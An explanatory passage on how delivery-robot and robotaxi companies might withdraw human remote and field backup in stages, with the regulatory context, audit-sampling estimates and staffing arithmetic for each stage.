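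Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance for driverless cars after companies refused to disclose how often they use it. He acknowledges that remote staff may be an important safeguard and doesn't want to abolish remote assistance. In July, after stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco had needed tow trucks, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through crime scenes or clogging intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A company could meet such standards with better software or with more staff, so meeting them wouldn't necessarily reduce human backup.

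### Withdrawing people by degrees

A delivery company can remove its human backup in stages. Each stage removes help with a different kind of failure, so evidence that justified one stage may not help justify the next.

| People who remain | What the robot must handle alone | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who watch constantly, plus field staff | Ordinary driving | Injury rate with operators watching, and how quickly they react |
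| Operators who answer requests, plus field staff | Noticing its own failures | Rate of dangerous failures it didn't report |
| Field staff only | Resolving nearly every request, or waiting where it blocks nobody | Where and for how long it stops without remote help, over a full year |
| Nobody | Every failure, including breakdowns | Rate at which robots remain stranded until a stranger acts |

Switching from constant human monitoring to help on request is safe only if the robot rarely fails without noticing. Auditors could review the complete video of 30,000 randomly chosen deliveries. If they found no dangerous failure that the robot had missed, the rate of such failures would be below one in 10,000 deliveries. At half an hour per delivery, the review would take 15,000 hours, or seven or eight people working for a year.

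Such an audit can also reduce the number of deliveries needed to estimate the injury rate. If one in 100 dangerous failures leads to a serious injury, then fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 deliveries implies fewer than one serious injury per million. The company can therefore review 30,000 trips instead of waiting for three million. But someone has to establish that proportion of one in 100, and the figure for a 35 kg robot won't apply to a 159 kg one. The audit would also need a definition of danger that includes failures nobody expected, such as driving towards clean glass.

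Before removing its remote operators, a company could test what happens when they don't answer. For a random sample of help requests from robots stopped in harmless places, the operator would keep watching but wait ten minutes before replying. The company could then count how many robots started moving again on their own. The test wouldn't cover robots stuck in dangerous places such as crosswalks, so the company would have to reproduce those cases on a closed course.

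The success rate would have to be very high. In the earlier example, 100 robots each ask for help every 30 minutes, which makes 200 requests an hour. If the robots solved 95% of these alone, field staff would still have ten rescues an hour. At 45 minutes each, including travel, the rescues would keep 7.5 people fully busy, about as many as the eight remote operators they would replace. The company would save no labour, and its customers would wait much longer. Field rescue alone would make sense only if the robots asked for help far less often or solved nearly every problem themselves.

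Better driving alone wouldn't be enough to remove the field staff as well, because a robot with a dead battery or a broken wheel can't drive. If one delivery in 10,000 ended in such a breakdown, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would leave about one robot a day on the sidewalk. A city worker, a stranger or a towing firm would have to collect it, and a company that paid a towing firm to be on call would still have human backup.
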